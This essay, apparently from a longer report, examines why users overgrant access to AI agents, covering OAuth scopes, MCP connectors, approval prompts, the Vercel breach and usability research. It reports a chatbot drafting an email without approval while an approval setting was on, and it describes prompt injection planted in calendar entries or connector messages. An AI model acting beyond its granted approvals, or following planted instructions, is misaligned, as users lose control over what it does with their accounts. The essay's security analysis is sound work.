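# Why people give AI agents too much access, and how platform defaults shape it

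## How AI agents get access and when it is too much

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose and carry out actions in other software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools. A plain chatbot produces text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command, change a setting in a cloud account or buy a train ticket. It may take many such actions in a row from one instruction.

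An agent can't do any of this until someone gives it access. Usually that is the user, who clicks through a consent screen or pastes in a key. An employer may limit what the user can grant, and so may the platform, the company that builds the agent product and chooses its default settings. Within those limits, people often overgrant, which means they give an agent more access, or more freedom to act unasked, than its task needs. Overgranting violates least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program or person should get only the access the job requires. The reasons people overgrant are disputed, and some people doubt that it is a mistake.

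### The routes in

The usual route to mail, calendars and documents is OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. An app requests access in scopes, which are named permissions such as "read all mail". Google offers developers fourteen scopes for Gmail alone. One only lets an app edit labels, while the widest lets it read, send and permanently delete everything in the mailbox. Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scope that will do. Users can sometimes limit access too. With the consent screen that Google (2025) brought to web apps and add-ons, they approve scopes one by one, so a script that asks for both spreadsheets and forms may get only spreadsheets.

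Once the user agrees, the app receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request. The security company Trend Micro pointed out in *The Vercel Breach* (2026) that such a token needs no password and keeps working after the user changes their password, and that people rarely review it after the first approval.

A stored key is a cruder way to give an agent access. Developers copy a long string from a service into a configuration file or settings page, where the agent's software can read it. Anyone who holds the key can use it. Thieves who took a key from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used about $600,000 of AI credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026).

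Companies control access to the cloud servers and storage they rent through identity and access management (IAM), a system of roles and policies that sets who may do what. An agent working under a role has all of the role's permissions, including any an administrator added years ago for another job.

Connectors are newer, and many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. Connecting two systems used to require an engineer to read the specifications, review the security and write the link. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, argue that MCP shifts this job to end users, who can install a connector from a public registry and leave the agent to work out how to combine the data. In their example, a product manager connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email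 and the customer support desk for ordinary daily work, without noticing that a malicious message in any one of these systems could now extract data from the others. Authentication in MCP is optional, and the early specification had none.

The last route needs no separate grant, because an agent that controls a web browser can do whatever the signed-in user could do there. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode reached Gmail freely, while ordinary chat mode did so only with the user's approval.

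### Reach and autonomy

Each of these routes determines an agent's reach, meaning what it can access. Its autonomy, meaning how much it may do without asking, is a separate matter. A coding agent that works unsupervised inside one folder, with no internet connection, has a lot of autonomy but little reach. An assistant has wide reach but little autonomy if it can open all its owner's accounts but must stop for permission at each step.

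The basic control on an agent's autonomy is the approval prompt, a request for the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Prompts interrupt users, so most products offer ways to avoid them. An allow rule, such as "always allow this tool to read my calendar", lets matching actions run without a prompt. In bypass mode, the agent acts without any approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a mode, which users nicknamed YOLO.

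An automated reviewer is a middle option, in which a model allows, blocks or escalates the agent's actions in place of the user. Users can't always tell whether one is active. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a visible switch for its reviewer, which was off by default. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking them while that setting was on. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by cutting off the tool.

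A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits what the agent can reach, regardless of what the user or a reviewer approves.

Prompts, allow rules and reviewers restrict what the agent does, but they don't stop someone who steals the agent's token and uses it to access the mailbox directly. Only the token's permissions limit what the thief can do.

### Three benchmarks of excess

"More than its task needs" sounds exact, but it requires a yardstick, and there are at least three in play.

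By one standard, access is excessive if the agent never uses it. An auditor can check this by comparing a log of the agent's calls with its list of permissions, but the log exists only after the agent has run. Errico and colleagues stress that nobody can determine beforehand the exact sequence of tools an agent will call. This is deliberate, because an agent that hits an error should try another way. Some access that goes unused was therefore a reasonable precaution.

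Another benchmark is whether the user would refuse the access on reflection, knowing what it allows. This lets the answer differ from person to person. One traveller wants an agent to send passport details to a specialist booking service, while another never wants them to leave the computer. Michael and Roesner use this case to argue against a single policy for all users. But researchers have to infer the user's judgement from interviews or surveys, since hardly anyone reflects when clicking to grant access.

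The third test counts the effects on everyone, including people who never saw the consent screen. Access is excessive if its expected harm (the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) exceeds its benefit. This is probably the right test for public policy, but it is also the hardest to apply because good figures for the probabilities are scarce.

An assistant can be granted more access than its task needs or than it uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her calendar for the coming week. Google has a scope for this, described as "View events on all your calendars". The assistant also requests the Gmail scope for reading, composing and sending mail, and she grants both. It reads the calendar and writes the summary without ever opening the mailbox.

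By the test of use, all of the assistant's access to her mail is excessive. She may disagree, because next week she wants the assistant to answer the invitations as well, and she would rather not go through the consent screen twice. Suppose instead that the assistant does open the mailbox, to find out what "Dr K., 3 pm" refers to, and reads her correspondence with a clinic. That access passes the test, but she might well have refused it had she thought about it.

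Some invented numbers illustrate the third benchmark. Suppose mail access saves her time worth $30 a year and has a 1% chance each year of being abused, which would cost her $1,000 and the people who write to her $5,000 in total. Her own expected loss is 1% of $1,000, or $10, so the grant is worthwhile for her. The expected loss to everyone is 1% of $6,000, or $60, twice the benefit. If b is the added benefit of the wider grant, p the probability of abuse, and h and H the harm to the user and to others, the grant is excessive for the user alone when p × h > b, and for everyone when p × (h + H) > b. A careful, self-interested person would make a grant that meets only the second condition, even though others would want her not to.

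An attacker can abuse an agent's access without stealing a token, by planting instructions for the agent to follow. Errico and colleagues list calendar entries, which can come from other people, among the places where this can happen. They borrow the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. With view-only access to the calendar, the assistant has the first two, but it can't send anything out unless another tool lets it. The mail scope lets it send data out and gives it access to far more private data.

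### The Vercel incident

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed a breach that happened through access that one employee had given to an AI office product.

Context.ai, a small company, released the product in June 2025. Its agents helped users build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and an optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

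An employer can block a grant like this. By default, Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations, lets an employee sign in to any third-party app, which can then request unrestricted Google data for that employee. An administrator can instead allow only apps that ask for a name, email address and profile picture, or block every app that nobody has reviewed. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's internal OAuth configurations "appear to have allowed" this grant, but neither company named the setting involved, so it may have been Google's default or one that Vercel chose.

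Context.ai now held the token. In February 2026, password-stealing malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, according to the security firm Hudson Rock, whose findings are reported in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It called in the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well.

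According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and then a Vercel environment, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are named values that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Customers could mark a variable "sensitive" to stop anyone from reading it back later, and the attacker got at variables without that mark. Trend Micro noted that this protection was off by default, so a variable was non-sensitive unless the customer changed the setting. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, spoke of "a capability however to designate environment variables as 'non-sensitive'", which makes it sound as if customers had opted into the less protected setting.

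The customers who had to replace their credentials had no part in granting the access. They had no dealings with Context.ai, and most had presumably never heard of it. They included crypto developers, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). The database company Upstash also told its users to replace any Upstash credentials they had stored on Vercel (Kavlak, *Using Upstash on Vercel?*, 2026). One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned him of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, though this is a single report. Vercel described the affected customers as a limited subset, and neither Vercel nor Context.ai put a figure on the damage.

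Soon afterwards, Vercel changed its command-line tool to treat new variables for live and preview sites as sensitive by default, according to release notes in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. It later replaced the toggle with a choice between two types, which it announced in *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*.

The theft alone does not show that the "Allow All" grant was excessive. The test of use cannot be applied, because neither company published the list of scopes or a log of what the office product used. The third benchmark requires the probability of theft, which cannot be worked out from one case. The case does establish that the person who made the grant was not one of the people harmed by it, and that the default settings of both the workspace and Vercel affected how far the damage could spread.

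The incident also raises a different question for each explanation of why people grant too much access. If tired attention is to blame, it matters how many consent screens the employee had already clicked through, and whether any wording would still have registered. If incentives are to blame, it matters what the employee stood to gain, perhaps a quicker slide deck, while the loss fell mainly on Vercel and its customers. A critic of platform design would ask why the product offered "Allow All" and why one employee could accept it for a whole company's data. A defender of wide access would ask whether the office product could have worked with less access, and whether better protection for stored tokens would have achieved more than a sterner consent screen.

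Put generally, the four explanations are these:

- Tired attention: people approve too much because prompts keep coming, and attention to a repeated signal declines, an effect known as habituation.
- Private incentives: people approve too much because they enjoy the convenience of a broad grant themselves while much of the risk falls on others.
- Platform design: people approve too much because platforms decide which scopes are on offer, how much friction (time and effort) each choice costs, and what happens if the user changes nothing.
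- Wide access is right: agents need broad access to be useful, much of what looks like overgranting is sensible, and the approval prompt is the wrong safeguard to rely on.

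## View one: repeated prompts teach users to say yes

The view that users tire of prompts comes from usable security, the study of how people handle passwords, warnings and permission requests. Its researchers argue that people grant too much access because requests come too often, use terms most people can't evaluate, and arrive when people are busy. They mostly don't blame users, because they think almost anyone who faced the same stream of requests would end up approving nearly all of them.

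Suppose a coding agent asks its user for approval 50 times a day, nearly always to list a folder or run some tests. Approving takes a second, while refusing stops the agent and leaves her to find another way to get the job done. Since nothing bad happens when she approves, she reads a little less each time. The prompts don't help much, because they show a command without explaining its consequences. A request she would refuse if she thought about it looks like all the others.

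Reading every request carefully takes time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user spends nearly three hours reading for every harmful request she catches.

### Attention to a repeated warning

Researchers used to study habituation indirectly, by watching people dismiss warnings and inferring that their attention had faded. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues looked for it in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing centres fell sharply when people saw the same warnings again. It also fell for repeated images of ordinary software, but less than for security warnings. The researchers concluded that habituation is "a natural consequence of how the brain works", not a sign of laziness or carelessness.

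Habituation also sets in quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning, with further declines after that. In two experiments, one using fMRI and one tracking the mouse cursor, people were much slower to tune out a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance.

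Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, ran the experiment over five days because a session in a scanner is not much like a working week. They found the same pattern, and the polymorphic warning kept its advantage throughout. Later work by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found that attention partly recovers between days, so a break from warnings helps somewhat.

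Brain scans show that people process familiar warnings less, but that doesn't necessarily mean they make worse decisions. Someone who already knows what a warning is about has little reason to study it again, and Temple University's (2017) account of the research notes that it would serve no purpose for the brain to spend maximum effort on everything. A field experiment that recorded what people did is better evidence that repetition wears down attention. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had participants download Android apps whose permission warnings they had manipulated. Over three weeks, people heeded the standard warnings substantially less, while those who got polymorphic warnings, which vary in appearance, still heeded them at a high rate at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reported a 20 percent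 gain from slight changes in appearance.

### Words people can't judge

Habituation can't account for some people, because they never paid attention in the first place. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Google did not review the apps, so users were supposed to protect themselves by reading this list. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) used an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 to test whether the list worked.

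In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched the 25 participants install a coupon app on their own phones. They met the participants in a coffee shop and did not reveal that they studied security. Of the 24 participants whose behaviour they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list existed, and ten didn't know it existed.

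Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. One woman said she used to worry about apps that wanted her location, but so many asked for it that she gradually stopped caring. That fits habituation well, since about 90% of apps came with permission warnings. The ten who had never noticed the list fit that explanation less well. They were focused on getting the app, and two of them mistook the page for legal terms of use.

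People who did read the list often misunderstood it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Still, some errors were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 30 who knew what it did.

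In the laboratory, Felt and colleagues asked participants whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To rule out an ability, a user must know that it requires a separate permission, and Android had 134 permissions at the time. One participant who had done some Android programming answered incorrectly because they did not know that sending texts required its own permission.

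Many of the mistakes were overestimates, which the researchers also considered risky because someone who believes that every app gets dangerous access has little reason to read any particular list. However, five of the 25 participants had looked at permissions at some point and could explain at least 70% of those on a familiar app. The researchers suggested that people like this might protect others by writing reviews, since 22 of the 25 read reviews before installing an app.

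### From install screens to runtime prompts

Even a user who read and understood the permission list could only accept everything or give up the app. Google had chosen to ask at installation partly because its developers feared that frequent prompts would teach people to say "OK" to any dialog. Felt and colleagues pointed out that most people dismissed the install screen anyway, and that it appeared before they could see why the app needed the access.

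In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied how much people disliked the access they had granted this way. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week, and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. Three quarters of these requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running. Afterward, they showed each participant screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, told them which resource the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented the access.

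Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall, participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they saw. They usually objected because the access seemed irrelevant to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. They objected to 43% of requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% from apps they were using.

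This is about as close as the phone research gets to measuring overgranting by what users would refuse on reflection, but it probably overstates the amount. Saying "block" in an exit survey has no consequences, while blocking a real request might break the app, and Wijesekera and colleagues conceded that participants might have been more permissive if they had understood why the app needed the data. The same study also shows why nobody could ask users every time, since apps obtained sensitive data, mostly location, about 5,100 times per user per day.

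Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions at runtime, while the user is in the app, and users can refuse one permission and grant the rest. The prompt normally appears when the app first tries to use the resource. This only partly solves the problem of context, because someone may sensibly let a map app read her location while she is looking at the map and be surprised that the app keeps reading it afterwards.

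The largest study of these prompts is by Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*. They recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their permission decisions for 30 days. Participants made about 36,000 decisions and denied 16.7% of the requests. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, found almost the same rate, 16%, in a much smaller American sample.

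A denial rate of one in six could mean that people approve requests carelessly or that most requests are reasonable. Participants denied 26.9% of requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had, so they were paying some attention. The most common reason they gave for granting a permission was that they wanted a feature that needed it (37% of grants). Few said they just wanted the screen to go away. These results count against a strong version of the tired-attention view, in which people approve whatever appears, although people who click without thinking may well give a better reason when surveyed.

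Participants also appear to have granted some permissions too freely. For a quarter of grants, they said they thought the app wouldn't work without the permission, a milder form of the pressure that the old install screen created. For 24%, they would have preferred to grant the permission only temporarily, and Android later added that option for location, microphone and camera.

Phone prompts are also fairly rare. The average participant in the study by Cao and colleagues made about 21 decisions in a month. Phone users should therefore become less habituated than people who supervise coding agents.

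The study suggests that explanations reduce denials, but an omission from its main figures leaves the size and even the direction of the effect in doubt. Participants denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those that didn't, and the difference held up after the researchers controlled for country, expectations and other factors. However, some apps show their own explanation first, with a "Not now" button, and never send the official request if the user presses it. The main figures leave out these refusals, and the researchers found 540 of them among the English messages alone. The main comparison included only 1,804 explained requests, of which users denied about 130. Adding the 540 would raise the denial rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This estimate is crude, since one person may press "Not now"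 several times for the same permission.

A lower denial rate is not necessarily good, because the developer who writes the explanation for a permission request wants the user to agree. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which found that a significant share of such explanations gave an incorrect purpose.

### Why people heed some browser warnings

Browser warnings give critics of the tired-attention view their best material. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users to see what happened after 25.4 million warnings. Browsers show malware and phishing warnings when a site is on a list of known dangerous sites. They show SSL warnings when they can't verify a site's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or just that the site's owner has set it up badly.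 These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through, continuing to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Clickthrough rates for the warnings ranged from 7% to 70%, which would be surprising if people inevitably stopped paying attention to them. The critics conclude that inattention is partly a result of design, and that a company whose users ignore its prompts should examine the prompts before blaming human nature. Akhawe and Felt also took the results as evidence against the stereotype of the "oblivious" user. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and most users then heeded it.

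Defenders of the tired-attention view can reply that people ignored the warnings that were common and often wrong. In the Chrome data, people saw 16.7 million SSL warnings but fewer than 400,000 phishing warnings. SSL warnings were also false far more often than malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. Earlier research had found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. Chrome also repeated SSL warnings on every visit to a site, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted them.

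The same pattern appears within Chrome's SSL warnings, which shared a layout and differed only in how they explained the error. The most common error, a certificate from an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57% of these, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attributed the difference to warning fatigue, though expired certificates may also surprise users more, because they tend to appear on sites that used to work.

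The reply explains much of the gap between kinds of warning, but less of the gap between browsers. Chrome and Firefox used the same list of dangerous sites, yet Chrome's users ignored malware warnings three times as often. One likely reason is that Chrome blocked a whole page if it loaded anything from a listed site, so users saw malware warnings on sites they trusted, while Firefox silently blocked only the dangerous part. Even where fatigue is the explanation, someone decided how often the warning would appear, as Google did when it chose to have Chrome ask again on every visit. A design decision can therefore lead people to approve too much by habituating them, and to that extent the tired-attention and platform-design views are compatible.

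The browser data cast doubt on the idea that people click through warnings because they don't understand them. Akhawe and Felt treated using Linux or a pre-release version of the browser as a rough sign of technical skill. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. On Chrome's most experimental version, users clicked through 55% of malware warnings. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers did not check whether these users were more skilled. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that programmers will be especially careful with the agents they supervise.

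### Fewer, plainer and better-timed prompts

If repetition, obscure wording and bad timing cause overgranting, the remedy is to reduce all three. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, since people who see warnings about harmless things learn that warnings don't matter. They also wanted prompts to state the risk instead of the technical resource, such as "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access". They advised against letting users decide on permissions one by one until people understood them better, but Android later allowed roughly that.

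The important information has to be in the prompt itself. In the browser study, people opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox. Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people much. About 85% of those who reached Firefox's last confirmation box went ahead, and Akhawe and Felt suspected that people decide once and then click whatever they need to.

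Wijesekera and colleagues proposed asking for permission only when an app's access is likely to surprise the user, for instance when she isn't using the app. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) developed this into a system that infers when circumstances have changed. If a user has let an app have some data in one situation, the system doesn't ask again in similar ones, but it makes a new decision when the situation changes.

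Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither of Android's methods suits agents. Nobody can list at installation everything an agent will need, and one task may require so many pieces of data that asking about each would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They propose software that predicts the user's answer instead. They asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in various situations, and trained a model that predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy, which means it got about one in seven wrong.

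Such a system also needs past decisions that reflect what the user wants, and if the tired-attention view is right, they may not. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue, and advise toolmakers not to treat them as stable preferences. Wu and colleagues collected their answers from people who had been told about the risks and had time to think. An assistant that learned instead from a tired user's approvals could turn a habit into a standing policy. Experiments on agent prompts can test how bad those approvals are more directly than studies of phones or browsers can.

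## View two: a broad grant pays the person who makes it

Someone who is alert and reads every word of a consent screen may still choose the broadest option because it suits her. She gets the convenience today, and the loss will probably never happen. If it does, it may come months later and fall mainly on her employer, its customers or the people who write to her. In the Vercel incident, one employee clicked "Allow All" and other companies had to replace their credentials. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality, and the second explanation treats overgranting as one.

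### Herley's case for ignoring advice

The idea that users who look careless may be acting sensibly is older than AI agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who reject security advice are making a rational economic choice. He complained that security experts treated users' time as free. He calculated that one hour from each of America's 180 million online adults was worth $2.6 billion at twice the US minimum wage.

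Advice that cuts a user's yearly chance of harm by Δp saves her an average of Δp × H a year, where H is her loss if the harm happens. If following the advice takes more effort than that, she is better off ignoring it. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow uses more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

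Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals lure people to fake websites to steal their passwords. The standard advice was to check the web address. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. The money at stake was also small. Herley put direct phishing losses in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks seemed to absorb nearly all of it. A federal rule limited a customer's liability for most unauthorised transfers to $50 if she reported the loss within two days, even if she had written her PIN on her card.

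Two arguments here lead to different conclusions about overgranting. The first, the economic explanation, is that users bear little of the loss and so have little reason to take care. The second is that the burden of following the advice outweighs everyone's losses combined, so ignoring it is best for society too. If the second argument held for agents, many broad grants would not be mistakes.

Herley's argument is stronger against reading every approval prompt than against limiting what an agent can reach. If the coding agent asks for approval 50 times a day and the user reads each prompt for ten seconds, the reading takes more than eight minutes a day, or about 35 hours over 250 working days. If that prevents a 1% yearly chance of harm, it saves time on average only when the harm would take up more than about 3,500 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. Choosing a narrow scope is a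 one-off job. If it takes ten minutes and prevents the same 1% risk, it saves time on average once the harm exceeds about 17 hours, though the user may lose more time later when the agent lacks access it needs.

It also relies on weak data. Herley admitted that for most attacks nobody knew how many users fell victim, so he relied on users' behaviour instead, reasoning that they had evidently found the advice too burdensome. But their behaviour only shows whether the advice is worthwhile for them, not whether it is worthwhile overall when other people bear the losses.

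### The compliance budget

Employees make a similar calculation about their employer's rules. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The burdens and benefits to the individual employee, both actual and expected, mattered most. Beautement and colleagues proposed that each employee has a limited budget for compliance and stops complying once security demands have used it up. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke rules they saw as conflicting with their productive work.

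Exhausting this budget is easily confused with habituation, because both make people take less care over the tenth request than the first. But a habituated employee has stopped noticing the request, while one who has exhausted her budget notices it and decides that it isn't worth the trouble. Changing a warning's appearance might help the first employee but would do little for the second, who needs fewer demands or a better reason to care. The budget also implies that strictness in one area can weaken compliance in another. If a company makes staff file a ticket for every permission an agent needs, they may put less effort into following some other rule, such as encrypting their laptops.

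The evidence for all this comes from people describing their own rule-breaking, and they have some motive to make it sound reasonable. Nobody can work out the size of the budget from 17 interviews, either.

### A model of the decision

The third benchmark of excess compares a grant's benefit with its expected harm. Adding the user's share of the loss turns it into a model of her choice. Let v be the yearly value to her of a broad grant over a narrow one, p the added yearly chance of harm, L the total loss to everyone if the harm occurs, and s her share of that loss. A self-interested user makes the broad grant when v > p × s × L, and the grant is excessive for society when v < p × L. She therefore makes an excessive grant when v lies between p × s × L and p × L. This range widens as s falls and disappears if she bears the whole loss.

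Suppose a broad grant saves a user $300 a year and carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss, of which she would bear 5%. Her expected loss is $100, so she comes out $200 ahead. The total expected loss is $2,000, so the grant leaves society $1,700 worse off. A narrow grant would be the better choice for her only if she bore more than 15% of the loss.

The table shows how three remedies would change the outcome, again with invented numbers.

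| Change | User's gain (v) | Her expected loss (psL) | Total expected loss (pL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $100 | $2,000 | She makes an excessive grant |
| Liability raises s from 5% to 20% | $300 | $400 | $2,000 | She chooses the narrow grant |
| Finer scopes cut v to $80 | $80 | $100 | $2,000 | She chooses the narrow grant |
| Better review cuts p to 0.1% | $300 | $10 | $200 | She makes the broad grant, which is no longer excessive |

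Finer scopes work because she has little reason to accept the risk of a broad grant when a narrow one does nearly everything she wants. Better review, such as vetting apps before employees can connect them and cancelling forgotten tokens, makes her choice less dangerous but also gives her even less reason to hold back. Anything that limits the damage from a breach, such as keeping customer data in a separate account, lowers L and does the same.

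Liability is harder to apply than the table suggests. A 20% share of a $200,000 loss is $40,000. Few employees could pay that, so in practice a company would have to. The company would then face the same problem with its own staff.

The model also leaves out benefits to other people. If the agent lets an employee finish a report in half the time, her employer gains too. Some grants that look excessive by these formulas would be worthwhile if that gain were counted.

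### Why cloud permissions pile up

Companies that rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google have been making this kind of decision for years through identity and access management (IAM), which is fiddly work. According to Unit 42's 2022 report *Identity and Access Management*, the average cloud service has 50 actions that an administrator can allow or withhold, and some have more than 500.

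An engineer setting up a program has to work out which permissions it needs. If she leaves one out, the deployment fails at once with an "access denied" error that she has to fix, but an unnecessary permission has no effect unless an attacker or a faulty program later uses it, and by then she may have changed jobs. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), which drew on more than 600 organisations, suggested that teams write looser policies after repeated errors of this kind. This was the company's interpretation, since configuration data doesn't show why anyone wrote a policy. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* suggested that services request everything they might ever need for a similar reason, to avoid having to go back and ask for more.

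People also have little incentive to remove a permission once it exists. The engineer who deletes it may break something that nobody remembers, and she gets no credit for preventing a breach. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) pointed out that when an employee leaves, someone closes her accounts, while a software identity can fall out of use without a departure to prompt its removal. Developers sometimes write these identities into code, which makes them harder to remove safely.

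Old keys accumulate for the same reason. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the share of Amazon cloud users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The share rose from about 17% to 29% among Google cloud users and fell to about 13% among Microsoft's. Each extra year gives a thief more time to find a key, though an old key doesn't necessarily give access to much.

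### Counting what nobody uses

Several companies have measured how much of this access goes unused, and nearly all of them sell a remedy. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) and its 2024 successor both promote a Microsoft product for trimming permissions. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security software. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) ends with an invitation to book a meeting about Oso's agent controls. Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security, and its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) used data from its own customers.

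| Report | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2022 | 680,000 identities in more than 200 organisations | 99% had permissions they hadn't used for 60 days |
| Microsoft, 2023 | More than 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of the permissions they held |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities | Identities used 2% of the permissions they held |
| Datadog, 2024 | Thousands of organisations | 18% of Amazon virtual servers had excessive permissions |
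| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million users of business applications | Users exercised under 4% of their permissions in 90 days |

The 99% figure is the most dramatic, and Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Threat Actors Have IAM Misconfigurations in Sight*, a page that advertises the report, calls it "staggering". It is also the least informative, because Unit 42 counted an identity as overly permissive if it had any unused permissions, even if it had used 999 out of 1,000.

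Microsoft's figures of 1% and 2% are probably so low in large part because many identities had full administrator rights. More than half of the identities it found were "super" identities, which can take any action on any resource, and by 2023 there were more than 51,000 permissions. Even an administrator who used 500 different permissions would have used only about 1% of them. Having so many full administrators is a serious problem, but a company would tackle it differently from thousands of separate grants that were each a little too broad.

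Oso's method could understate the excess, because it counts kinds of action and ignores how many records each covers. By this measure, someone who is allowed to read 500 customer files and opens only one has used the whole permission. The report also has "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text under one heading, so it may not have been edited carefully.

Datadog more usefully counted servers with permissions that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, such as the ability to read all of an account's stored data or take control of other machines. Fewer than 1% had outright administrator rights. On Google's cloud, 33% of virtual machines had sensitive permissions through a default account. Datadog's 18% and Unit 42's 99% differ largely because the two used different definitions.

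By the test of use, then, excess access is very common in the cloud. It is less clear whether this access is excessive by the test of expected loss, because none of these companies measured what the unused access was worth. A permission that an engineer needs only once a year or in an emergency looks unnecessary in a 60-day or 90-day window.

One change between 2022 and 2023 does fit the economic explanation. Microsoft reported that the share of software identities that were inactive fell from 80% to 40%, but super identities still made up more than half of the total, and the share of permissions in use barely changed. Deleting an unused identity is fairly safe, while restricting one that is in use could cause an outage, so a cautious engineer would delete the unused identities and put off restricting the others. Microsoft credited its own product with the improvement, but it had no comparison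 group.

### The Capital One breach

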